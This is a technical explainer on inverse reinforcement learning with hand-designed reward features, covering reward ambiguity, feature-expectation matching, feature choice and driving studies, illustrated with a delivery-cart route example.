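# Hand-designed reward features in inverse reinforcement learning

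## Reward functions, features and why behaviour does not settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, the reward function it is trying to maximise. A reward function assigns each situation a number, higher for better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function first, and an algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. This suits chess, where a win, a draw and a loss have obvious values, but not driving, where the reward must balance many considerations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of these (following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane) and admit that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving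 well. Demonstrating good driving is easier, so the engineer records a competent driver, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the recording.

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) stated it formally and gave three algorithms. Economists had already worked for years on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

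Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and some of them are absurd. To narrow the choice, designers commonly write down a short list of features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Features are measurable quantities such as travel time or distance to a pedestrian.

### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. The last component is the reward function R.

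A policy π specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Its value is the expected discounted total reward, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is given everything except the reward function R. In place of R, it has the behaviour of a demonstrator (often called an "expert" in the literature), either as a complete policy or, more realistically, as a finite set of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the demonstrator went through.

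The example used throughout is a delivery cart that a person steers from a depot to a door along one of three routes. Grass is hard on the wheels.

| Route | Minutes | Grass (tens of metres) | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The reward of a route is −c₁ × minutes − c₂ × grass, where c₁ is the penalty for a minute and c₂ the penalty for ten metres of grass. For this demonstrator both penalties are 1, which gives the totals in the last column, so the demonstrator takes B. The learner sees the map and the choice of B, but not the penalties. Trips are short, so the example ignores discounting (γ = 1).

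### What the choice leaves open

If the demonstrator cared about nothing, every route would be worth zero and all three would tie for best, so B would be optimal. The zero reward therefore fits B, and it would have fitted A or C equally well. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the general problem "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

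Ng and Russell's exact test for membership of that set shows why the zero reward always gets in. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* restates it for a finite set of states. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's action is a₁ in every state. Write R as a column with one reward per state, and let P(a) be the table of next-state probabilities under action a. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

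(P(a₁) − P(a)) (I − γP(a₁))⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every entry, where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP(a₁))⁻¹R is the list of state values under the demonstrator's policy. The first bracket compares where a₁ leads with where a leads. So the test only asks that the demonstrator's action never leads, on average, to worse states than another action would. R enters linearly and the right-hand side is zero, so R = 0 passes, and if some R passes then so does 5R.

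That second fact is the rescaling ambiguity. Costs of 1 and 1 send the cart down B, and so do costs of 7 and 7, because reward has no natural unit. A constant reward in every state also passes the test, and *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites it as the standard example of the problem. But it passes only in tasks that never end. If the cart receives a flat 2 units for every minute on the road, route A becomes the best of the three, because longer trips now earn more reward.

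The third ambiguity is harder to spot. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, which the literature calls a potential, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward of every step. Say route B passes a gate, and let Φ be 5 at the gate and 0 at the depot and the door. The step onto the gate now earns 5 extra and the step away from it loses 5, and route B still totals −8. An observer of routes cannot tell a demonstrator who is delighted to reach the gate, and equally sorry to leave it, from one who never notices the gate. In general the additions along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … cancel in a chain:

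[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Only the starting state's potential remains in the sum, and no policy affects where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because engineers add such "shaping" rewards to speed up learning and needed to know which ones leave the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved the converse, that any change to the reward other than positive rescaling or adding potential differences may change which policy is optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

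An observer who watches one demonstrator in one known environment cannot fully recover the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the best actions best, which leaves open how much worse the other actions are. If the demonstrator chooses B over A, the observer cannot tell from that choice whether the demonstrator found A slightly worse or unbearable. More recordings do not help, because these limits hold even with infinite data. Russell's original abstract had already noted that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

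Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome, and a learner who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can usually tolerate it. It is a problem for Rawat and Rust, who want to predict how people respond to a changed environment, because two rewards that imply the same behaviour under the old transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under new ones.

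### Rewards as weighted sums

The hand-designed approach starts from k features of a state, φ₁(s) to φₖ(s), which form a vector φ(s). It assumes

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where the weights w₁ to wₖ say how much each feature adds to the reward or takes from it. The weights are the same in every state. The feature span is the set of all reward functions that some choice of weights produces. For the cart, φ consists of minutes and grass, and the true weight vector is (−1, −1). Abbeel and Ng scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward itself between −1 and 1. Their examples of driving features include whether the car has just collided with another and whether it is in the middle lane.

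A linear reward has a convenient consequence for the value of a policy, and most of the field's algorithms rest on it. Start from the definition of value, with E for the expectation over the trajectories that π produces:

value of π = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)]
= E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)]
= w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]
= w·μ(π).

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because w is constant and expectations are linear. The remaining term, μ(π), is the vector of feature expectations, which contains the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. If a cart with γ = 0.9 is on grass at its second and third steps and nowhere else, its discounted grass total is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Without discounting, the feature expectations of "always take B" are (6, 2), and the value is (−1, −1)·(6, 2) = −8. A demonstrator who tosses a coin between B and C has feature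 expectations (5, 3.5) and a value of −8.5.

However large the environment is, a policy's value under any reward in the span of the k features depends only on its k feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations are therefore equally good under every such reward. If two policies' feature expectation vectors are a distance ε apart, their values differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length 1 or less. Abbeel and Ng use this to match a demonstrator's performance, though they acknowledge that they may never recover the demonstrator's reward. Feature expectations are easy to estimate from recordings by taking the discounted sum of each feature along each trajectory and averaging across trajectories.

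### Demonstrators who are not perfectly consistent

People do not always take their best route. Suppose the cart's demonstrator usually takes B but takes C one morning and A another. A learner that assumes strict optimality must find costs under which all three routes tie. A and B tie only if c₂ is twice c₁, and B and C tie only if c₁ is one and a half times c₂. Both conditions hold only when both costs are zero, so two careless choices erase everything the learner had inferred about the costs.

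The noisily rational model avoids this by making worse trajectories less likely without forbidding them:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × reward of the trajectory).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all available trajectories gives probabilities. The confidence parameter β sets how closely behaviour follows the modelled reward. With the true costs and β = 1, the demonstrator takes A on 9% of trips, B on 67% and C on 24%. At β = 0, the demonstrator takes each route on a third of trips. At β = 3, the demonstrator takes B on 95% of trips.

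The model changes what behaviour can reveal. The odds of B against C are exp(β × the difference in their rewards), so frequencies now carry information about the size of the gaps, which a single optimal choice hides. The zero reward also loses its immunity: it predicts equal thirds, and enough trips will refute it. Rescaling survives in a different form. Halving β and doubling both costs leaves every probability as it was, so the data only speak to the product of β and the weights, and the analyst has to fix one of them by convention. Shaping survives completely. It shifts all routes from the depot by the same amount, and the shift cancels when one divides by the sum. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a short proof for the related model in which the agent applies an exponential rule to each action separately, weighing what the action is worth in the long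 run. (The two versions come apart when the environment itself is random. The cart's roads are not, so whole routes will do.)

Noise makes a demonstrator's reward easier to infer, but this depends on the noise having exactly this exponential form, and Skalse and colleagues remark that it rarely does in human demonstrations. The formula also has an interpretation from economics, in which the demonstrator always takes the best option, but each option carries a bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see, drawn afresh each time from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. This gives the same exponential choice probabilities. Kang proves that no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish the two interpretations, so an apparent mistake may be a choice made for a reason the observer did not record.

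### The feature list as an inductive bias

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, a learning method needs an inductive bias to choose among them. An inductive bias is a restriction on the hypotheses the method will consider, or a preference among them, and every method of inverse reinforcement learning has one.

With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy contains |S| × (|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. A reward with a separate entry for every state and action has |S| × |A|. Even a complete record of the demonstrator's policy therefore leaves the reward short by |S| numbers, one for each state, which is exactly the freedom in choosing a potential Φ. The bias has to supply these missing numbers. Rawat and Rust give an example of one way to do this, in which each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator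 chooses it. Under the exponential choice model, this reward fits any demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, but it contains no information beyond that behaviour.

A feature list replaces a separate reward value for each state with k weights, one per feature. One of Abbeel and Ng's test environments was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a reward that depends on the cell has 16,384 unknowns. They divided the grid into blocks of 16 by 16 cells and used one feature per block, which reduced the unknowns to 64. These features were certain to be adequate because Abbeel and Ng had generated the true reward block by block, but nobody can be certain of this when the demonstrator is human.

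The restriction removes only some of the ambiguities. It rules out most shaping terms, because an arbitrary potential difference is seldom a weighted sum of a few chosen quantities. A learner whose only features are minutes and grass, for example, cannot represent a reward for reaching the gate, though adding "arrived at the gate" and "left the gate" as features brings that ambiguity back. Zero weights are still possible, as is every positive multiple of the true weights. Some genuinely different weights also fit the behaviour. A demonstrator with penalties of 1 and 1.5 faces totals of 10, 9 and 11.5 and also takes B. The number of such alternatives has to be measured.

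With only three routes, the cart's feature list rules out almost no reward function. If the weights may take either sign, two of them can reproduce any pattern of differences among three routes. The list begins to constrain the rewards when a fourth route is added. A new route of 8 minutes with ten metres of grass has a reward of −9 before anyone has driven it, whereas a learner that keeps a separate number for each route has no estimate for it.

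*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses other biases, namely sparsity and rank priors, which favour rewards with few non-zero entries or a simple, repetitive structure. Cao and colleagues instead collect more data, and show that observing the same demonstrator in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. Economists often treat the reward of one action per state as known, such as the cost of replacing an engine. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, arguing that it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the estimated reward can fit every observed choice and still be false. Feature lists can mislead in the same way. If the cart's demonstrator took B for its shade, minutes and grass would explain the choice just as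 well.

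## Choosing the list of features

A feature list determines which situations the learner has to treat as alike, because two states with the same feature values get the same reward whatever the weights are. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that a more flexible formula does not help, since even a neural network gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Much of the designer's work is therefore to imagine pairs of situations that the demonstrator would value differently and check that some feature differs between them.

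### Common kinds of feature

The simplest feature is an indicator, which is 1 when something is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up an indicator along a trajectory gives a count. A feature list for road routing might consist mostly of counts and totals, such as left turns, traffic lights and kilometres of motorway. The minutes and grass in the cart example are also totals.

Abbeel and Ng used fifteen indicators in their highway simulator. Five recorded the car's position across the road (three lanes and the off-road strip on either side). The other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, one for each car length from −7 to +2. Each distance bin has its own weight, so the reward can vary with distance in any shape. But this requires ten weights where one might have been enough, and a driver who is never four car lengths from the nearest car provides no information about the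 weight for that bin, even if the recordings include many examples at three and five.

The alternative is to use the distance itself as a feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four features for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table: the hand's horizontal distance to a laptop, its horizontal distance to a person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup is. Learning four weights takes little data, but the reward then changes linearly with each distance. Moving from 5 to 15 centimetres away from the laptop changes the reward by as much as moving from 105 to 115 centimetres, though hardly anyone would care equally about both moves.

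A penalty zone is a feature that penalizes a car for being close to another road user. *DTPP* (2023), a planning method for automated driving, converts the distance d to the other road user into a Gaussian bump, which is highest at contact and fades with distance. If the bump is exp(−d²/2), with d in metres, the penalty falls from 1 at contact to 0.61 at one metre and 0.01 at three. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, first divide the distance by the car's speed, so the zone grows as the car goes faster. The feature's weight changes only the height of the bump, so somebody has to set the width separately. Samavi and colleagues tried several values for constants of this kind and kept those that did best on the training data.

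Squared terms can express a preference for a middle value. A weight on speed alone can only make faster better or slower better, so Samavi and colleagues use −(v − v_d)², where v is the car's speed and v_d is the mean speed of the four nearest cars. That feature cannot represent a driver who likes to go 5 metres per second faster than the traffic. Listing v and v² separately would allow it, because

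−(v − v_d)² = −v² + 2v_d·v − v_d²,

and the last term does not depend on what the driver does. Weights of −1 on v² and 60 on v make 30 metres per second the best speed, while −1 and 70 make it 35. With one extra weight, the data can set the preferred speed.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose the cart's demonstrator minds grass only when it is wet. Let g be the amount of grass on a stretch of path, in tens of metres, and let r be 1 in wet weather and 0 in dry. The learner looks for weights in w_g·g + w_r·r. Dry grass carries no penalty, so w_g must be 0. Wet pavement carries no penalty either, so w_r must be 0. These weights wrongly give wet grass no penalty, because a weighted sum of g and r penalizes grass equally in all weather.

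The remedy is to list the product g × r as its own feature and give it a weight of −1. The reward is still a weighted sum, so everything that follows from linearity, including the use of feature expectations, still holds. Samavi and colleagues use a similar product when they multiply their penalty for being close to the car behind in the new lane by the squared distance to the centre of that lane. The penalty therefore applies while the driver is crossing and falls to zero once the driver reaches the centre. Listing every possible product soon becomes impractical, since even fifteen features have 105 pairs.

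A similar difficulty arises when the reward depends on history. If the cart's wheels clog only after 30 metres of grass in total, no weight on grass can express this, because the weighted sum gives every metre the same penalty. The designer has to add the running total to the state and then define a feature on it. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) does something like this for lane changes, with features that average the last half second of driving or measure its trend.

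Designers leave some features out deliberately. Suppose that route C crosses a particular corner of the lawn, and consider two explanations of the cart's behaviour. Under "avoid grass", the penalty is 1 for each minute and 1 for every ten metres of grass, as in the original example. Under "avoid this spot", the penalty is 0.5 for each minute, zero for grass and 2 for crossing the corner.

| Route | Cost under "avoid grass" | Cost under "avoid this spot" |
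|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 4 |

The reward gaps between routes are identical under both explanations, so the noisily rational model predicts the same route frequencies, and no number of recordings at this site can separate the two. The feature list rules one out because it contains only minutes and grass. One corner of the lawn has the same feature values as any other stretch of grass, so no choice of weights can express "avoid this spot".

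At a new site, the cart can take a 9-minute paved route or a 5-minute route that crosses 60 metres of lawn. "Avoid grass" gives the paved route a cost of 9 and the lawn route a cost of 11, so at β = 1 it predicts the paved route on 88% of trips. "Avoid this spot" gives them costs of 4.5 and 2.5, since the corner is not at the new site, and predicts the lawn route on 88% of trips. The recordings don't support one prediction over the other. The only basis for choosing is the designer's judgement that people care about grass in general and not about that corner.

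### Units as a hidden preference

When several weight vectors fit the data, many methods prefer small weights or bound their size, so the units of the features affect which weights they choose. Suppose the learner has seen one choice between two routes, and the demonstrator took the route that was 2 minutes shorter and had 20 metres less grass. Either feature could explain the choice. The learner picks the cost vector with the smallest Euclidean length that makes the total cost of the chosen route lower by 1. The solution is the vector of differences divided by its squared length. With grass in tens of metres, the differences are (2, 2) and the costs are (2, 2)/8 = (0.25, 0.25). With grass in metres, the differences are (2, 20) and the costs are (2, 20)/404, or about (0.005, 0.05).

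| Unit for grass | Cost of a minute | Cost of ten metres of grass | Best of routes A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.005 | 0.495 | A |
| Tens of metres | 0.25 | 0.25 | B |
| Hundreds of metres | 0.495 | 0.005 | C |

The same observation and rule yield three different routes. Each tenfold change of unit shifts the inferred trade-off between time and grass a hundredfold, because a feature with large values needs only a small weight to explain the choice. More varied data would override the effect of the units. If the learner also sees the demonstrator take B at the original site, and assumes that this choice was optimal, ten metres of grass must be as undesirable as an extra two thirds of a minute to two minutes. The risk that units will determine the result is greatest when there are few demonstrations, which is also when designers rely most on a feature list.

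Requiring every feature to lie between 0 and 1, as Abbeel and Ng do, does not fix the features' relative scales. Distance across grass, for example, satisfies the requirement both in kilometres and as a fraction of the longest lawn. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) describes a related convention, in which the learner combines known cost functions, each at most 1 in absolute value, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. This fixes the overall scale of the reward, which behaviour does not determine, but one function may still be much smaller than the others.

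Samavi and colleagues use min-max normalisation, which subtracts a feature's lowest value and divides by its range, so every feature runs from 0 to 1. The features' relative scale then depends on the extremes in the data. One recording with 500 metres of lawn would make the cart's grass range ten times wider and shrink every other difference in grass to a tenth of its size, as a change of unit would.

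Bounds on single weights have a further effect when the learner must also infer how consistent the demonstrator is. Song restricts every weight to between −2 and 2 and lets the weights absorb the confidence parameter, so the bound limits how consistent a driver can appear as well as how much any feature can matter. If the cart's learner used this bound and measured grass in hundreds of metres, it could not represent the true weight of −10 at β = 1.

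### Features that overlap

Designers often list the same concern twice. Suppose the cart's list has both "tens of metres of grass" and "minutes on grass", and the cart always takes half a minute to cross ten metres of grass. The two features are then linearly dependent, and the demonstrations constrain only their combined contribution to the reward. Weights of −1 and 0 fit, and so do 0 and −2, or even +1 and −4, which reward distance on grass but heavily penalise time on it. All three pairs give ten metres of grass a reward of −1 at this site. On a steep lawn, where ten metres take a full minute, they give −1, −2 and −3.

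Overlap between features does not shrink the feature span, and it does not harm predictions as long as the features keep moving together, but it prevents anyone from interpreting the weights one at a time. Listing a concern twice also makes the preference for small weights count less against it, just as measuring it in smaller units does. Two copies of a feature with weights of 0.5 each contribute the same reward as one copy with a weight of 1, but the weight vector has length 0.71 instead of 1.

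The driving features of Samavi and colleagues overlap in this way. The first five are distance from the target lane, deviation from the speed of traffic, sharp steering, closeness to the cars ahead and closeness to the car behind. Two more repeat the closeness penalties but make them larger when the neighbouring car has just departed from a forecasting model's prediction. When the forecast is exactly right, each new term is a rescaled copy of the old one. Samavi and colleagues report that erratic driving was rare in their recordings, so most of the data constrain only the combined weight of each pair.

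### Short lists and long lists

A learner needs fewer demonstrations when the list of features is short. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person who shows a robot once how to carry a cup around a laptop. A learner that works from raw positions can find many explanations for this, for instance that the person likes curved paths or happened to want the cup upright. A short list that includes horizontal distance to the laptop rules out most of these explanations. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also requires more demonstrations as the list gets longer. They ran their grid-world learner twice, once with all 64 blocks of the grid as features and once with only the blocks that carried a reward, about six on average. The learner needed fewer demonstrations with the shorter list, but only because someone who knew the true reward had chosen that list.

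Adding a feature widens the span and usually leaves more of the reward undetermined. If the designer adds "this spot" to the cart's list, the learner can express both explanations of the cart's behaviour and every mixture of them. One mixture, with penalties of 0.75 for a minute, 0.5 for ten metres of grass and 1 for the corner, reproduces the same gaps between A, B and C. At the new site, this mixture gives the paved route and the lawn equal reward. The learner can then make no prediction for the new site, where the shorter list gave a confident one that might have been wrong.

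At the extreme, a list has one indicator for every state and can express any reward that depends only on the state. Abbeel and Ng note that one feature for each pair of state and action makes rewards fully general. Such a list lacks the inductive bias of a shorter one, so what the learner infers about one square of lawn doesn't carry over to the next. The learned weights also can't be used at a new site, because its squares are different.

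Bobu and colleagues favour learning features, but they grant that a well-chosen list gives good estimates from little human input. They object that even experts cannot write down everything a person might care about, and that designing a single complicated feature can take a lot of trial and error. Both points seem right. A designer who is unsure whether to include a feature has to weigh the extra demonstrations it will require against the chance that people care about it, and the demonstrations may not reveal how likely that is.

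### Comparisons of hand-made lists on recorded driving

Driving is the best-studied case, because public datasets contain thousands of human trajectories. Naumann and three colleagues devoted a 2020 paper, *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions*, to how well learned cost functions reproduce highway driving. Samavi and colleagues refer to it as a detailed survey of the available features. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.)

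To test whether people care about something, researchers often fit the weights with and without a feature for it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) did this for courtesy towards other drivers, using 100 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California for fitting and 53 for testing. The cost function with courtesy reproduced the human driving better.

Samavi and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison for their two unpredictability terms, on 917 training and 163 test lane changes from American and German highways. For each test case, they generated the best trajectory under the reward with and without the terms and measured its average distance from the path the human took. Adding the terms reduced this error on all seven test sets, by 1% to 14% and by 5.86% on average. The errors without the terms were about 3 to 6 metres, so the reductions were 5 to 85 centimetres, which is small compared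 with the variation between lane changes.

Samavi and colleagues raise the main objection to this design themselves. Almost any extra feature that is not too closely related to the existing ones might improve the fit, because it makes the reward more flexible. Testing on lane changes not used for fitting guards against fitting noise, but the new feature may still be a proxy for something else that drivers respond to. A useful control would have been to scramble the unpredictability terms by giving each car the forecast errors of another car.

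Song's 2026 study compares longer lists of features for cut-ins, lane changes into a gap so tight that the car behind has to brake. It uses about 880,000 samples from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The base model has ten features that describe the current moment. The second adds indicators for situations such as "dangerous" or "risky" and three interaction terms. The third adds features of recent history and has 25 weights for the cut-in decision. The fourth combines 13 features with short simulations of what the surrounding cars will do next.

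The best models exceeded 75% accuracy, but drivers stayed in their lane in about 78.5% of the samples, so a model that never predicted a cut-in would do about as well. Precision and recall are more informative. The finer indicators gave the highest precision, with 51.0% of predicted cut-ins happening. The history features gave the highest recall, with 49.0% of actual cut-ins predicted.

Song also reports that an established physics-based model had a precision of 4.4%. This is a weak baseline, since predicting cut-ins at random would have been right about 21.5% of the time. Both models are weighted sums of terms that people chose, although Song presents the contrast as one between a utility function that researchers assumed and one derived from data. The physics-based model uses predicted acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash, and it sets its weights by a different method. The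 result is evidence for Song's terms and fitting procedure, but it provides little evidence about whether hand-designed features are adequate.

Greiser, Rathgeber and colleagues (2026) vary the size of the model more directly in *Bilevel Inverse Optimal Control for Lane-Change Costs in Automated Driving*. They fit quadratic costs, whose terms are squares and products of measured quantities, to a large set of real lane changes. How closely the model reconstructed the driving depended on how many terms the algorithm could adjust. Letting a neural network vary the cost parameters improved the reconstruction further. This suggests that fixed weights may limit accuracy even when the list of features is reasonable. But weights that change freely with the situation remove the main benefit of the list, which is that a policy's value depends on just k feature expectations.

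### Where lists come from now

Researchers still write many feature lists by hand. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) defends the choice on the grounds that people can interpret the resulting costs and standard control software can optimise them directly. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which generates human-like traffic for driving scenarios, also uses a weighted sum of features.

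Other systems learn part of the list. *DTPP* has ten features. Four describe the car's own motion: speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and lateral acceleration. A fifth is the hand-made collision bump. A neural network produces the other five, which capture interactions with other road users and have no individual names. Bobu and colleagues instead have a person teach the robot one feature at a time.

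Language models are the newest source of features. Merker and colleagues write that recent models make it easy to extract relevant features from a description of the task. In their experiments, though, they defined the features themselves and used a language model only to remove irrelevant ones. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also relies on engineers to choose the cost terms, but it gets the weights from a language model instead of from demonstrations. The prompt contains the fixed list of terms, a description of the traffic situation and any request from the user, and the model returns a whole-number weight from 0 to 10 for each term.

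## Fitting the weights to demonstrations

Once the features are chosen, the learner needs weights that explain the demonstrations. Most methods follow a template set out by Arora and Doshi: they guess weights, solve the decision problem under them, compare the solution with the demonstrations, adjust the weights, and repeat until the two are close. The methods differ in how they measure closeness and in what they do when many weight vectors fit or none does.

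### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng measure closeness by feature expectations. Their four-step algorithm needs the recordings, the feature list, a model of the environment, and a solver that finds the best policy for any reward.

1. Average the discounted feature totals of the recordings to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E. Pick any policy as a start and compute its feature expectations.
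2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin t. In symbols, maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + t for each policy π in the collection.
3. If t is no larger than a tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the problem a support vector machine solves to find the widest gap between two groups of points, here the demonstrator and the learner's policies.

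Suppose the cart's learner starts from "always take A", whose feature expectations are (10, 0). The demonstrator's are (6, 2). The margin is widest when w points along the difference, (−4, 2), which gives a minute a penalty of 0.89 and ten metres of grass a bonus of 0.45. The bonus for grass is wrong, but it arises because the only comparison so far is with A, and the demonstrator spends less time and crosses more grass than A would. These weights make C the best route, so C joins the collection. The weights must now favour B over both A and C. The widest margin is 1.02, with penalties of 0.64 per minute and 0.77 per ten metres of grass, which give A and C a total penalty of 6.40 each and B a total of 5.38. B is now the best route, so the next margin is zero and the algorithm stops.

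The cart now drives exactly as the demonstrator does, but its weights equate ten metres of grass with 1.2 minutes, when the true figure is 1 minute.

Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version, which needs no special solver for step 2. It keeps track of the closest point to μ_E it has reached so far and subtracts that point from μ_E to get the weights. After solving for a new policy, it draws a line from the current point to that policy's feature expectations and moves to the point on the line nearest μ_E. In the cart example, the learner moves 56% of the way from A to C and reaches (6.66, 2.79), the average it would get by taking A on 44% of trips and C on the rest. The remaining difference, (−0.66, −0.79), points in the same direction as the weights above, though the two versions agree here only because the example is so small.

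Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019), showed that the projection version is an instance of a general optimisation method from 1956. The feature expectations of all policies, including random mixtures, form a solid shape with flat faces. Its corners belong to policies that never randomise, and there can be |A|^|S| of them, far too many to list. In each round, the Frank-Wolfe method only has to find the corner furthest in a given direction, which means solving the decision problem for one set of weights. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε at least quadruples the bound. Zahavy and colleagues add steps that take probability away from unhelpful earlier policies, which makes the number of rounds grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

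When the algorithm stops, it has produced a set of policies, at least one of which does nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true reward. The designer can inspect them and choose one. The learner can instead draw one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close to μ_E as possible, and it never needs more than k + 1 policies to do this.

### What matching guarantees

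The guarantee, that close feature expectations mean close values, takes three lines to prove. Let π be a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of μ_E, and let w be any weight vector of length at most 1. Then

|value of π − value of the demonstrator| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E|
≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖
≤ 1 × ε = ε.

The first line uses the linear reward, the second applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the third uses the two assumptions. Abbeel and Ng's own limit on the weights also keeps the length at most 1.

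This proof covers every bounded reward in the feature span at once, so a learner that only has to imitate does not need to identify the true weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, motivates the method this way. The learner does not need to see the demonstrator's actions either. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) studies "imitation learning from features alone", where the data consist only of feature vectors. For example, a learner might learn to drive from a video that shows how the car moves but not how the driver uses the pedals.

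Matching the demonstrator's average feature values guarantees only that the learner earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, who may choose badly. If the demonstrator tosses a coin between B, which earns −8, and C, which earns −9, the learner also averages −8.5, less than it would earn by always choosing B. The guarantee also covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. A driver who always keeps 20 metres behind the car ahead has the same average distance as one who alternates between 10 and 30 metres. If distance is the only feature, matching treats the two as equally good.

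The learned reward is harder to use at a new site, where an error in the weights that nothing at the original site would have exposed can change the choice of route. Suppose the cart can take a paved route of 11 minutes or a 5-minute route across 55 metres of lawn. For the demonstrator, the lawn route is equivalent to 10.5 minutes on pavement, so the demonstrator would cross the lawn. The learner's weights count ten metres of grass as 1.2 minutes, which makes the lawn route equivalent to 11.6 minutes, so the learner would take the paved route.

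Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state this limit precisely for linear rewards on known features. Demonstrations in one environment give information about only some directions in the space of weights, and the learned reward carries over only to environments where behaviour depends on much the same directions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which a reward learned from a single demonstrator carries over when the environment changes slightly.

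### How many demonstrations it takes

The learner never knows μ_E exactly and has to estimate it from m recordings. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm reaches a policy within ε of the demonstrator's value if

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, the formula requires about 5,300 recordings for 5 features and about 76,000 for 50. A reward of at most 1 per step adds up to at most 10 after discounting, so ε = 1 allows a loss of a tenth of the largest possible total. The formula does not depend on the size of the environment, which Arora and Doshi count among the method's advantages.

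The number of features matters because the errors in their estimated totals add up. If each of the k totals is off by ε/(2√k), the whole estimate is ε/2 from the truth, which leaves the other ε/2 for the algorithm's own inaccuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives the number of recordings needed for that accuracy.

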